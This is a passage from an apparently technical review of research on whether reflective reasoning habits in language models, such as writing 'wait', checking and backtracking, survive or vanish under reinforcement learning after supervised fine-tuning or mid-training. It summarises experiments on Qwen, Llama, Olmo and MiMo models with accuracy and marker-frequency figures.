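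Luo and colleagues attribute the losses to errors accumulating in longer answers. If a model gets each calculation right 99% of the time and never repairs a mistake, it completes 10 calculations without error 90% of the time, but 60 calculations only 55% of the time. They tested this on generated sums with 5 to 15 operations, which avoid the complications of real mathematics problems. Training the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 8,000 traces reduced its accuracy on these sums by 30% and lengthened its answers from about 600 tokens to 3,600. In the examples they read, a model trained on 8,000 traces kept repeating "wait" and restating equations while making similar arithmetic mistakes, whereas one trained on 64,000 traces checked its steps more effectively. If the early reflection had worked, it should have caught many of the extra errors.

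Some of the damage may have come from noisy updates rather than from the shortage of traces. Luo and colleagues increased the batch size (the number of examples behind each update) from 8 to 128 as the datasets grew, but kept the learning rate the same. Every run had roughly 3,000 to 4,000 updates, and those in the run on the smallest dataset were much noisier.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* by changing only the model. They trained Qwen3 base models of four sizes on the same 20,480 mathematics traces with the same settings. On MATH-500, the 14-billion-parameter model improved from 77.8% to about 95%, with answers averaging 5,300 tokens. The 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 58.9% to 56.2%, and its average answer grew from 1,700 tokens to 16,800. On one number theory problem, it found the correct candidates early, then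 repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of tokens.

Ren and colleagues also compared how well the largest and smallest models predicted the tokens of 11 long training traces. The largest model's advantage was often clearest on words such as "therefore", "alternatively", "wait" and "check". The researchers infer that the small model had learned local calculations reasonably well but was worse at predicting when to reconsider. This fits the loss calculation above, but the evidence is weak. The largest model may simply have memorised more of the training traces, and the ranking of words used raw counts, which favour common words.

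The number of parameters is only a rough guide to which models will benefit. Ren and colleagues also trained models on traces from Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. These traces are full of trial, checking and backtracking but contain hardly any mathematical knowledge. Training on them raised Qwen3-14B's score on MATH-500 from 77.8% to 91.5%, while training on 20,000 worked mathematics solutions without long reasoning raised it to 82.4%. InternLM2.5-20B, which is larger but weaker at mathematics, improved only from 53.7% to 54.5% with the Countdown traces.

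The Countdown result for Qwen3-14B is good evidence that imitation can teach a capable model a procedure as well as the words that go with it. But Ren and colleagues did not separate first answers from later corrections, so the gain may have come mostly from better first answers, as it did in Kang and colleagues' work.

Even Qwen3-14B went through a stage of long, unproductive answers. After 20 updates on the mathematics traces, its MATH-500 accuracy had dropped to about 68% and its answers averaged 22,700 tokens. On programming problems, phrases that signal backtracking appeared 17 to 19 times per thousand tokens after 40 updates. By the end of training, at 640 updates, they appeared 8 times per thousand in correct answers and 10 times in incorrect ones, while accuracy had risen from 37% to 55%. These phrases can therefore become less frequent during SFT as the model improves, and a developer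 who starts RL from an early checkpoint may be using a model that backtracks often but gains little from it.

### An unreliable habit as a starting point for RL

Training a model to reflect might still be worthwhile even if it reflects at the wrong moments, because RL can only reinforce what the model samples. Suppose a model makes the same mistake in all sixteen of its answers to a problem. If it writes "Wait" after 10% of its steps, regardless of whether they are right, there is an 81% chance that it will write "Wait" immediately after the mistake in at least one answer. If it writes "Wait" after 0.1% of its steps, the chance is under 2%. If the model then fixes the mistake and reaches the correct answer, RL can reinforce that answer. On this view, imitation only has to make reflection common enough to sample, and RL can then teach the model when to reflect.

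Some SFT methods aim to prepare a model for RL. According to Yu and colleagues, fitting the examples too closely can concentrate the model's probability on a few continuations and leave RL little to explore. The methods they describe change the weights on tokens so that plausible alternatives keep some probability.

Luo and colleagues provide evidence both for and against starting RL from an unreliable habit. They ran GRPO on three small Qwen2.5 models, using versions first trained on 0, 8,000 or 128,000 long traces. The versions trained on 128,000 traces improved faster and finished clearly ahead of those trained on none. This was also true of the 0.5-billion-parameter model, which finished 13% above the version trained on none even though the traces had made it less accurate before RL.

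The versions trained on 8,000 traces did worse throughout RL than those trained on none. They had learned to reflect often but unreliably. The length limit may be part of the reason, since RL cut answers off at 8,192 tokens and an answer without a final result gets no reward. Reflection may not be the only reason the larger dataset succeeded, because its 128,000 worked solutions also teach a great deal of mathematics.

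Models trained on long traces gave much shorter answers early in RL, while their accuracy rose. RL may have removed repetition, empty checks or some useful checks. Luo and colleagues did not measure reflection after RL, so their results don't show which of these RL removed.

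## An experiment in which RL erased a trained-in reflection marker

The clearest case of loss comes from an experiment that Kou and colleagues published in October 2026. They fine-tuned a small model on traces full of "Wait," and counted the word before and after running RL. They had preregistered a prediction that RL would make the word more common, but it disappeared.

### The seeded-marker experiment

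Kou and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model trained on a lot of mathematics that hardly ever writes "wait" on its own. They fine-tuned it on 512 short, correct reasoning traces in which sentences opened with "Wait,". They then ran GRPO for 400 steps, using the same recipe they had already applied to the base model without this fine-tuning.

After fine-tuning, the model wrote "wait" 7.52 times per thousand tokens, or 18 to 19 times in an average answer of 2,466 tokens. After RL, it did not write the word once in 3,066,514 tokens. At the earlier rate, that much text would have contained about 23,000 occurrences. Meanwhile, accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the average answer shrank to 767 tokens.

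In two runs of the same RL recipe without seeding, the base model reached 74.4% and 74.2%, only slightly less than the seeded model, so the word was not necessary for an improvement of this size.

Kou and colleagues repeated the experiment with fewer traces, with other sentence openers and with a longer limit on answers. These are the rates of "wait" in each version:

| Traces used for fine-tuning | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens after fine-tuning | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens after RL |
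|---|---|---|
| 512 with "Wait," | 7.52 | 0 |
| 64 with "Wait," | 1.60 | under 0.001 |
| 512 with the opener deleted | 0.03 | under 0.01 |
| 64 with the opener deleted | 0.03 | 0 |
| 512 with "Wait,", longer limit (finished answers only) | 7.45 | under 0.01 |
| 512 with "Next,", longer limit | 0.02 | 0 |

After fine-tuning on the same traces with the opener "Wait," deleted, the model almost never wrote the word, so it had learned the habit from the word itself and not from some other feature of the traces. RL did not introduce the word when the fine-tuning data lacked it.

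### Whether the length limit explains the loss

The length limit was a serious confound in the first run. RL cut answers off at 3,072 tokens, and 48.4% of the fine-tuned model's answers reached that limit. Unfinished answers got no reward, so RL strongly favored shorter answers, whatever words they contained. "Wait" might have vanished only because it tended to appear in long answers.

The version with 64 traces is some evidence against this. Only 18.5% of its answers reached the limit after fine-tuning, yet RL removed "wait" almost entirely, leaving two occurrences in about 2.5 million tokens. Kou and colleagues also looked separately at answers that finished within the limit, and in the 512-trace version the rate of "wait" in those answers fell from 6.91 per thousand tokens to zero. The loss of long, unfinished answers during RL therefore does not fully explain the drop in the overall count.

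For a more direct test, they repeated the whole experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens. To do this, they had to extend the amount of text the model could handle at once, using a technique called YaRN. They decided in advance to attribute the loss to length if finished answers kept at least half of the original rate of "wait", and to conclude that RL had penalised the word itself if the answers kept less than a fifth. The answers kept 0.03% of the original rate, which met the second criterion.

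Truncation is therefore unlikely to explain the whole loss, but long answers were still at a disadvantage. Even with the longer limit, 23.3% of the fine-tuned model's answers were unfinished when RL began. In a separate check with the same settings, about a fifth of its answers got stuck in loops. If many of those loops contained "Wait,", answers with the word would still have received less reward than answers without it.

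However, 18.6% of answers still reached the limit after RL had eliminated "Wait", so dropping the word evidently did little to help the model finish. Accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%, a smaller gain than in the first run.

The word "penalised" could also mislead, because GRPO has no term for individual words. "Wait" presumably appeared more often in below-average answers, and the experiment does not show why those answers scored worse.

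### A neutral opener for comparison

Kou and colleagues also replaced "Wait," with "Next," in the 512 traces. "Next," has no reflective meaning, so this version shows what RL does to a sentence opener the model has only learned to repeat. With the original length limit, about 12% of the "Next," usage remained after RL.

RL therefore removed most of the neutral opener as well. Much of the loss of "Wait" may come from how RL acts on any verbal habit learned from a little fine-tuning, rather than from anything specific to reflection. "Wait" disappeared completely, while some uses of "Next," remained. But "Next," is a natural word in a step-by-step solution, and the 12% may be roughly how often this model would use it anyway. In the runs seeded with "Wait,", where fine-tuning had not taught the model to write "Next,", that word became 4.83 times as frequent during RL.

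The comparison also raises doubt about what the model had learned before RL. An invented trace about the pencils might read "17 × 20 = 340. Wait, 17 × 4 = 68. Wait, the total is 408." Replacing "Wait" with "Next" would make the text more natural and lose nothing. Kou and colleagues counted the word but did not test whether the fine-tuned model used it to catch errors. If it didn't, RL erased a verbal habit, and the model's ability to correct itself may not have changed.

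### How far the result applies

The experiment shows that RL can completely remove a marker that fine-tuning has made frequent, even while accuracy nearly doubles. It is weaker evidence about what usually happens, because the model is small, unusually strong in mathematics for its size, and able to reach about 74% accuracy without ever writing "wait". A model that makes more mistakes might have more use for reflection, or might be too poor at it to benefit. All the seeded runs also used the same RL recipe, and Kou and colleagues list a second random seed only for the unseeded version.

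The fine-tuning was also very light. Even Luo and colleagues' smallest dataset had 8,000 traces, and RL had quite different results after fine-tuning on a larger one. Kou and colleagues predicted that "wait" would survive RL better after fine-tuning on 512 traces than on 64. It didn't, but both datasets are too small to show whether "wait" would have survived with a much larger one.

### Reflection added by continued pretraining

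Developers who add synthetic reflection during mid-training may use billions of tokens. A direct way to test whether the reflection lasts would be to continue pretraining one base model on two mixes that differ only in their reflective text, run the same RL on both resulting models, and measure reflection throughout. No such test seems to have been published for Llama, OLMo or any other base model that is weak at reflecting.

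The nearest thing to one is another experiment by Kou and colleagues, on the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model, which had acquired "wait" in mid-training. Kou and colleagues ran their own GRPO recipe on it for 400 steps, once without a KL penalty and once with a small one. The table gives the rate of "wait" after RL as a multiple of the rate before, with 95% intervals:

| | All answers | Finished answers |
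|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty | 0.81 (0.76 to 0.87) | 0.93 (0.85 to 1.01) |
| Small KL penalty | 0.97 (0.91 to 1.04) | 1.13 (1.05 to 1.22) |

RL removed at most about a fifth of the marker's occurrences. Among finished answers, the marker did not clearly become less common without the penalty, and it became slightly more common with it. Other recipes have multiplied the marker's frequency, both in this base model and in Xiaomi's MiMo.

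Mid-training may well make a marker durable where light fine-tuning does not, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to show this. The Olmo model is almost five times as large, comes from a different family and had seen far more reflective text. Even before RL, it wrote "wait" more often after errors than after correct steps, so RL may have preserved the word because it was useful, regardless of how the model learned it. Also, no one trained a version of Olmo 3 without the thinking traces for comparison.

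A model can also lose a marker before RL begins. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 base model, which is much weaker at mathematics, rarely wrote "wait". After SFT it never wrote the word, and neither preference tuning nor RL brought it back. Post-training (everything after the base model) reduced the rate in finished answers from 2.21 to 0.90 and from 1.39 to 0.72 in the two smallest Qwen3.5 models, but raised it in two larger ones. The Qwen3.5 figures don't show whether RL or another stage caused these changes.

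### Checking rose while backtracking fell

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, tracked several kinds of reasoning step rather than a single word. They started from a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that had been through instruction-following SFT but not RL. They fine-tuned it on a DeepSeek reasoning model's traces for four kinds of logic puzzle, keeping only traces that reached a correct solution. They then trained it with RL on the same kinds of puzzle, rewarding both complete and partly complete solutions. They used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that calculates its updates for whole answers rather than token by token.

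Neither stage included any mathematics. Maniparambil and colleagues then gave the model 100 very hard competition problems from a benchmark called OlymMATH-Hard, with 32 attempts at each. A classifier divided the answers into passages and sorted them into nine types. The table gives the average number of passages per answer for three of these types:

| Type of passage | Before puzzle training | After SFT | After RL |
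|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a result | 0.1 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| Proposing something to test | almost none | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Backtracking (rejecting a line of reasoning and returning) | almost none | 0.41 | 0.08 |

SFT on puzzles had taught the model all three habits (checking, proposing and backtracking), and they carried over to mathematics. RL then strengthened checking and suppressed the other two. The model backtracked about once for every 10 checks after SFT, but only once for every 70 after RL. On the training puzzles, proposing and backtracking fell even further, by 95% to 98% over 20 steps of RL.

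In this experiment, the model checked its earlier work more often after RL, but it lost most of its tendency to give up on an approach that had failed. Whether reflection survived therefore depends on which of these behaviors counts as reflection.

Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that the model had become better at choosing the right approach to the puzzles, which made backtracking mostly a waste of effort. This is plausible for the puzzles, and on one of them, Bridges, accuracy rose from 28.0% to 79.5%. But it can't explain the hard mathematics problems, where the model backtracked only a fifth as often even though the success rate per attempt barely changed, from 2.7% to 2.8%. The model seems to have learned to backtrack less on the puzzles and carried that habit over to problems where it was much less suitable.

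Although the model lost backtracking, the share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 23% to 29%. Maniparambil and colleagues attribute this gain to longer chains of calculation and checking.

Maniparambil and colleagues also ran a second version of RL with a bonus for correct answers to which the fine-tuned model would have assigned low probability. Backtracking stayed at about its level after SFT, and the model solved 36% of the problems at least once. This is only weak evidence that losing backtracking kept the first version from solving some problems. The version with the bonus solved 16 problems that the first version did not, through 24 successful attempts out of 512. Only three of the 24 contained the patterns of proposing and backtracking that they were looking for, so the bonus must also have helped in some other way.

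The classifier is another source of uncertainty. It learned from labels supplied by DeepSeek models and matched them with an average score of 0.80, where 1 is perfect. Its errors may also differ between checkpoints, as those of Kou and colleagues' judge did. The falls of 70% to 80% on mathematics and more on puzzles are probably too large to come entirely from classifier errors, but the exact figures are less certain. The result also comes from only one model and one family of RL algorithms.

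### Smaller and more selective declines

Reflection that was not deliberately seeded in a model can also decline during RL. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran RL on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the base model that Kou and colleagues later seeded. They counted answers containing "rethink", "recheck" or "recalculate" on six mathematics benchmarks. The count fell slightly as answers became shorter when they trained on 1,209 problems, but it rose when they trained on a single problem.

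Since shorter answers contain fewer of most words, the difference between the two runs is more informative than the fall. Both runs used the same base model, so that difference must come from the RL data and its effects on training, such as the change in answer length.

Some developers explicitly reward short answers. *REA-RL* (2025), a paper on making reasoning models more efficient, reports that adding only such a reward caused a severe drop in reflective words on easy problems, while the model kept reflecting on hard ones. An average over both would show a partial loss, but not that nearly all of it came from the easy problems.

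Backtracking can also shift from failed attempts to successful ones while the total stays about the same. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) compares a small reasoning model before and after RL, with 100 attempts at each of 80 problems. The average number of backtracks fell from 31.4 to 27.7 in failed attempts and rose in successful ones. The paper interprets this as RL reducing futile corrections and moving effort towards problems that the model can solve. Part of the shift could also come from a change in which problems the model solves. If RL enables the model to solve some harder problems, its successful attempts will include more that require backtracking, even if it backtracks no more on any given problem than before.

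The most controlled of these results comes from *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025), which describes transformers with as few as one million parameters that learned to check their own steps on tasks such as multiplication. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the models' own checks with checks whose error rates they set. GRPO raised the share of steps with reflection to 59.8% when one type of checking error was set at 10%, but the share fell to zero when the same error was set at 40%.

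Here the researchers changed only the reliability of the checks, so this is good evidence that unreliable checking can cause RL to eliminate reflection. The same thing may have happened to the seeded Qwen model, if its "Wait"s rarely led to a useful correction. But the result may not apply to language models, because this model had only a million parameters and a fixed error rate, while a language model is much larger and can become better at checking during RL.

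### An earlier case: models that stopped revising

Researchers had encountered a similar problem before long reasoning traces became common. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) studied correction over two turns. A model answered a math problem, received a message that there might be an error, and answered again. The message was the same whether or not the first answer was right, so the model had to judge whether anything needed fixing.

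Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, was bad at correcting its own answers. Its first answers were right 52.6% of the time and its second answers 41.4%. It changed a wrong answer to a right one on 4.6% of the problems and a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8%.

Kumar and colleagues first tried SFT on synthetic corrections, made by pairing the model's wrong answers with right ones. Second answers became slightly more accurate than first ones (54.2% against 52.4%), mainly because the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. They then added pairs in which both answers were right, to teach the model when to leave an answer alone. The model then left its answers alone too often. First and second answers were both 55.0% accurate, and no answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

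Their experiments also show why examples of correction may fail to carry over. As SFT went on, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of first answers from the original model, but considerably worse at correcting the first answers it now produced itself.

When RL rewarded only the correctness of the final answer, the models learned to give the best first answer they could and then make superficial changes or none at all. Kumar and colleagues call this "behavior collapse". A message always prompted the second attempt, so the result does not show how often the models would have reconsidered unprompted. Kumar and colleagues' own method, SCoRe, adds a reward for progress between the two attempts, and it improved self-correction on mathematics by 15.6 percentage points over the base Gemini model.

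## Experiments in which trained-in reflection survived or grew

In other experiments, RL preserved or strengthened a trained-in habit of reflection, even though the reward still depended almost entirely on the final answer. Several used number puzzles, which people usually solve by trying a combination, seeing that it fails and trying another. Reflection is obviously useful there, so these results may not apply to tasks with a more direct route to the answer.

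### Priming Llama to solve Countdown

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, used the same RL to train two small base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, to play Countdown. In one of their puzzles, the player has to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. Trying 30 + 4 − 3 gives 31, so the player starts again with 30 − 25 = 5 and gets (5 + 3) × 4 = 32.

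RL ran for 250 steps with PPO, an algorithm that resembles GRPO but uses a second model to estimate how much reward to expect. Qwen ended at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%. To find out why, Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini count four habits in the models' answers:

- verification, or checking a result against the goal;
- backtracking, or giving up on an approach that has failed;
- subgoal setting, or aiming for an intermediate step;
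- backward chaining, or working back from the target.

Before RL, Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama. During RL, Qwen's accuracy rose as it verified and backtracked more often, while Llama rarely did either.

The researchers next trained the habits into Llama before RL. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve Countdown puzzles using only the habits they specified. One dataset showed all four habits, one showed only backtracking, and three paired backtracking with one of the others. Each dataset contained 1,000 traces, and they fine-tuned Llama on it for five epochs. After the same RL as before, the fine-tuned Llama models matched or outperformed Qwen.

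During RL, backtracking and verification increased in the Llama model primed with all four habits, while subgoal setting and backward chaining declined. But each of the declining habits persisted in a model primed with only that habit and backtracking, so whether a habit survived depended partly on what else the model had learned.

Two control datasets tested whether longer output alone would help the models. One had empty reasoning, and the other had as many placeholder tokens as there were tokens in the traces with all four habits. After RL, Llama primed on either dataset reached only 30% to 35%, about the same as with no priming. Empty reasoning also harmed Qwen, which stopped using the habits it had started with.

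Another dataset showed all four habits, but every trace in it ended in a wrong answer. Llama did just as well after RL when it was first trained on these traces as when it was first trained on correct ones. The reflection in a trace can be correct even if the final answer is wrong. For example, a failed trace can include a correct check that 31 misses the target of 32, followed by another attempt.

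The accuracy results are strong evidence that the habits helped, since the same RL achieved far less without them. The evidence that the habits grew is weaker because it comes from a judge model, and Kou and colleagues found that such a judge can get the direction of a change wrong. Judging is easier in Countdown than in most mathematics, though, because a check usually compares a number with a stated target.

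Gandhi and colleagues also saw the unprimed Qwen model shift from explicit to implicit checking during RL. Earlier, it wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it listed one attempt after another until it found one that worked, still rejecting wrong combinations but without commenting on them.

### Adding the habits through continued pretraining

The priming traces came from the same puzzle that the models later practised in RL. Gandhi and colleagues therefore ran a separate test with OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. They used Qwen2.5-32B to check samples from this collection and a similar one for backtracking and verification, and found that both were rare.

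They used the same classifier to select one set of documents that showed the four habits and another that showed almost none. Qwen2.5-32B then rewrote both sets as questions with written-out thoughts and answers. For the first set, they also instructed it to include the habits in the thoughts, so some of the reflection in the training text was probably synthetic. Each dataset had 8.3 million tokens.

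Gandhi and colleagues continued pretraining Llama-3.2-3B on each dataset and then applied RL. The model trained on text rich in these habits performed about as well as Qwen and kept showing the habits frequently throughout RL. The model trained on the other text improved little and behaved much like the original Llama.

This is closer to a controlled test of mid-training than Kou and colleagues' runs on Olmo 3, which had no comparison model trained without the thinking traces. Both Llama models were trained on the same amount of text in the same format. But the two datasets came from different documents, so they may have differed in subject or quality as well as in reflection. They were also far smaller than the 100 billion tokens used in Olmo 3's mid-training. The experiment shows that a weak base model can learn reflection from general mathematical text and keep it through RL on a puzzle,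 but it covers only one model and one puzzle.

### Building reflective traces from a model's own attempts

Claude and DeepSeek-R1 are much stronger than the models trained on their traces. In *SkillFactory*, Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to teach a model to reflect without using a stronger one. Their main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, and Countdown puzzles with three numbers.

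The model first attempted each puzzle 64 times, using four differently worded prompts. It then wrote several short reflections on each attempt, ending each with a verdict of correct or incorrect. A program knew the true result and kept only the reflections with the right verdict. Finally, it joined several attempts and their reflections into one trace that always ended with a correct attempt. With invented numbers, part of such a trace might read:

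> 3 × 11 + 7 = 40. The target is 44, so this is incorrect. My previous answer was incorrect. I will now try again. (7 − 3) × 11 = 44. This matches the target, so it is correct.

The real traces also had tags around every attempt and reflection. Correct attempts always outnumbered incorrect ones, so at least half of the retries followed an answer that was already right. Phrases such as "But wait, let me think about it again" could follow either a correct or an incorrect attempt. Training on these traces therefore taught the model to retry quite freely, but the verdicts in them were always accurate.

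Sprague and colleagues fine-tuned the model on traces built from 4,000 puzzles. They then ran GRPO for 150 steps on 1,000 other three-number puzzles, with no KL penalty and a reward only for correct answers. The table gives average accuracy on harder puzzles, with four to six numbers:

| Preparation before RL | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 15.8% |
| The model's own rearranged attempts | 2.8% | 25.1% |
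| Traces from DeepSeek-R1 | 11.7% | 21.2% |

The rearranged attempts hardly improved the model by themselves but led to the best result after RL, so accuracy after SFT was a poor predictor of accuracy after RL here. Nearly all of the advantage over RL alone came from the four-number puzzles, where accuracy was 42.1% against 18.7%. On six-number puzzles, the two models were about level, at 13.9% and 14.1%. Larger models also benefited. For two 7-billion-parameter models, average accuracy on the harder puzzles was 37.0% against 25.7% (Qwen) and 65.3% against 51.1% (Olmo 3).

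The small Qwen model still reflected after RL, writing about seven tagged reflections per answer on four-number puzzles. Sprague and colleagues scored its verdicts with F1, which combines how often a verdict is right with how many of the relevant cases the model catches, and is 1 when both are perfect.

| Task | F1 on correct attempts | F1 on incorrect attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown, three numbers | 0.96 | 0.92 |
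| Countdown, four numbers | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Making a word from scrambled letters | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| Three-digit multiplication | 0.35 | 0.81 |

The model's checking was excellent on the puzzles it had trained on. On other tasks, its scores for incorrect attempts overstate how well it checked, because if two-thirds of the attempts at a task were wrong, a model that rejected every attempt would score 0.80 on the incorrect ones. The low scores on correct attempts show that it often failed to recognise a correct multiplication. All of these scores were measured after RL. Without matching scores for the fine-tuned model before RL, we can't tell whether RL improved the checks or only preserved them.

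Other comparisons do suggest that the reflections were useful. When Sprague and colleagues deleted them from the training traces and kept only the strings of attempts, average accuracy after RL on tasks other than Countdown fell from 32.0% to 23.3%. RL without preparation reduced accuracy on three-digit multiplication from 36.1% to 14.5%, whereas the model prepared with full traces reached 38.0%. After RL alone, the model tended to give very short or broken answers to unfamiliar tasks, so the traces may have helped partly by getting it into the habit of writing out its work.

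The researchers also prompted the models to try again after using their normal allowance of 4,096 tokens. On Countdown, the model prepared with its own attempts gained 5.3 points and the model trained by RL alone gained 1.2. But the extra attempt slightly reduced the prepared model's accuracy on several other tasks, including grade-school mathematics. Part of the gain on Countdown came from breaking out of repetitive loops, so it doesn't measure correction alone.

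In a separate experiment on general mathematics and science questions, Sprague and colleagues varied the number of traces used to prepare a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for RL. After RL, the model averaged 42.1% on four benchmarks when prepared with 1,000 traces, 40.6% with 10,000, and 38.0% with none. They suggest that the model learns the basic habits early, so more examples from the same model add little.

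### Teaching Llama to search

Countdown rewards search, but a similar method has also worked on competition mathematics. In *ASTRO*, Kim, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on text describing a search through possible solutions.

They produced the searches with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of partial solutions and spends more effort on promising branches. At each point, a Llama model proposed eight next steps. It then completed the solution 16 times from each step, and the share of correct completions measured how promising that step was. A program then selected up to two branches that ended in different wrong answers and one that ended in a correct answer, and joined them into a single path.

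Llama rewrote each path as ordinary prose. Wherever the path returned to an earlier step, the program inserted "But wait, are we solving the problem correctly so far? Hmm..." The text then expressed doubt and described going back or starting over. The program also inserted the question between some good steps and after the final one, followed by a statement that the solution seemed correct. Because the same question came before both outcomes, the model had to learn to decide, after asking it, whether there was a mistake.

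The final dataset had 36,100 traces, with about 18,700 returns to an earlier step and 8,200 complete restarts. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model once on this dataset. They then ran a variant of GRPO with no KL penalty on about 8,700 mathematics problems that the fine-tuned model solved between 1% and 75% of the time.

The average number of backtracks per answer rose overall during RL. Answers grew from 1,600–1,800 tokens to about 6,000, and accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 69.6% to 81.8%. Across the checkpoints, the number of backtracks correlated with accuracy on three benchmarks, with coefficients of 0.82 to 0.85. Almost anything that increases steadily during successful training will correlate with accuracy, so this is weaker evidence that frequent backtracking helps than Kim and colleagues take it to be. Because answers more than tripled in length, the number of backtracks per answer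 could also have tripled without the model backtracking any more often per token.

A comparison model provides better evidence. It learned from the same number of solutions to the same problems, drawn from the same search trees but without reflection or backtracking, and then went through the same RL.

| Training traces | MATH-500 after SFT | MATH-500 after RL | AMC 2023 after SFT | AMC 2023 after RL |
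|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct solutions | 65.8% | 79.8% | 45.2% | 60.5% |
| Solutions with search | 69.6% | 81.8% | 51.9% | 64.4% |

The model trained to search stayed ahead after RL, and it also led by 2.9 points on the 2024 AIME. But the benefit was modest. The comparison model made most of the same improvement during RL, and the gap narrowed on both benchmarks in the table. Kim and colleagues did not report how much the comparison model reflected after RL, so it may have developed some of the same habits by itself.

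Growth in reflection was also sometimes unstable. When Kim and colleagues tried their method on the newer Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the model's answers became extremely long after some RL steps and its accuracy collapsed. They left that model out of their results. A developer who watched only answer length or the number of backtracks might have mistaken the early part of this failure for success.

### How much backtracking helps

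In *ASTRO*, all the search traces had one or two wrong turns. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied that number. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and three kinds of puzzle: Countdown, Sudoku, and Arc 1D, in which the solver works out a rule from examples and applies it to a row of cells.

Conventional search programs generated the traces. For Countdown and Sudoku, a program found a route to the solution and then added a set number of wrong branches, each followed by a return to the correct route. For Arc 1D, it applied a wrong rule before trying another. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each number of backtracks and then ran RL without a KL penalty.

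| Puzzle | Accuracy before any training | Best number of backtracks | Accuracy after RL with that number | Accuracy after RL with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D | 1.8% | 0 | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Countdown | 0.4% | 1 | 69.7% | 38.9% |
| Sudoku | 0% | 5 | 28.9% | 14.4% |

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder puzzles with more possibilities to search need more backtracking in the training traces. The results fit that conclusion, but they cover only three puzzles, and the traces for Arc 1D came from a different kind of search. The Sudoku results are also erratic, since training worked with no backtracks and with five but broke down with one and with ten. If difficulty alone determined the right amount of backtracking, one backtrack should not have done worse than none. Distinguishing a real optimum from unstable training would require repeated runs.

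Cai and colleagues also tested whether the traces had to be correct. On Countdown, traces from QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, led to similar rewards during RL whether they ended in right answers, wrong answers or no usable answer. This agrees with Gandhi and colleagues' result. But the traces did have to be about the right puzzle. When Cai and colleagues paired each puzzle with a trace from a different one, accuracy after RL was 0%.

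Cai and colleagues report accuracy, not how often the models backtracked after RL, so their results don't measure persistence directly. A model might learn from traces with one backtrack and end up using ten, or none. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), who also used Countdown and Sudoku in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, give a reason to expect such changes. They found that detailed search traces can tie a model to one way of searching and make its answers needlessly long. RL then let models that had learned to backtrack find new and much more efficient strategies. A trained-in habit can therefore help a model during RL without surviving in its original form.

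### The word "wait" in Olmo 3 and MiMo

Kou and colleagues studied reflection at a larger scale by measuring how often models released with their intermediate checkpoints wrote "wait" on MATH-500 at successive training stages. MiMo is a 7-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi whose pretraining data already included reasoning traces.

| Model and stage | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before → after | MATH-500 accuracy, before → after |
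|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, mid-training | 0.04 → 4.03 | 0.1% → 35.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B, training on long documents | 4.03 → 4.94 | 35.7% → 51.2% |
| Olmo 3 7B, RL from the base model | 5.07 → 12.68 | 52.3% → 84.9% |
| MiMo 7B, RL from the base model | 4.95 → 6.62 | 65.8% → 76.4% |
| MiMo 7B, SFT | 4.95 → 3.77 | 65.8% → 85.6% |
| MiMo 7B, RL after SFT | 3.77 → 6.65 | 85.6% → 87.6% |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B, RL after SFT and preference tuning | 3.86 → 4.52 | 90.0% → 91.0% |
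| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, RL after SFT and preference tuning | 4.52 → 4.23 | 91.4% → 93.0% |

(The Olmo 3 base model appears with two slightly different rates because the figures for RL are averages over six rounds of sampling.)

The word became more common in both models that went straight from the base model to RL, by about 150% in Olmo 3 and 34% in MiMo. Kou and colleagues conclude that RL after SFT barely changes the word's frequency. This is true of the Olmo 3 Think models, but by their own figures it raised the frequency by about three-quarters in MiMo and about two-thirds in Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning.

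Olmo 3's rate increased overall, but it peaked at 17.0 per thousand tokens at step 1,900 and fell to 12.4 in the final released model. Someone comparing only the last two checkpoints would have concluded that RL was removing the word.

The rate also rose more on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, than on the much harder 2024 AIME. It went from 4.62 to 17.10 on GSM8K and from 5.03 to 7.37 on AIME. If the model were writing "wait" mainly in response to its own mistakes, the rate should probably have risen more on the harder problems.

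On one problem that the model could solve throughout RL, the base model wrote "wait" 10 times and the final model wrote it 36 times, in a solution only about 28% longer. The base model used the word to question a result, as in "Wait, is that correct?" The final model also used it to restate something already right, as in "Wait, 2 is 2/1." Across all the problems, sentences that opened with "wait" shrank from an average of 11.8 words to 6.1, and repeated forms such as "Wait, wait" became more common.

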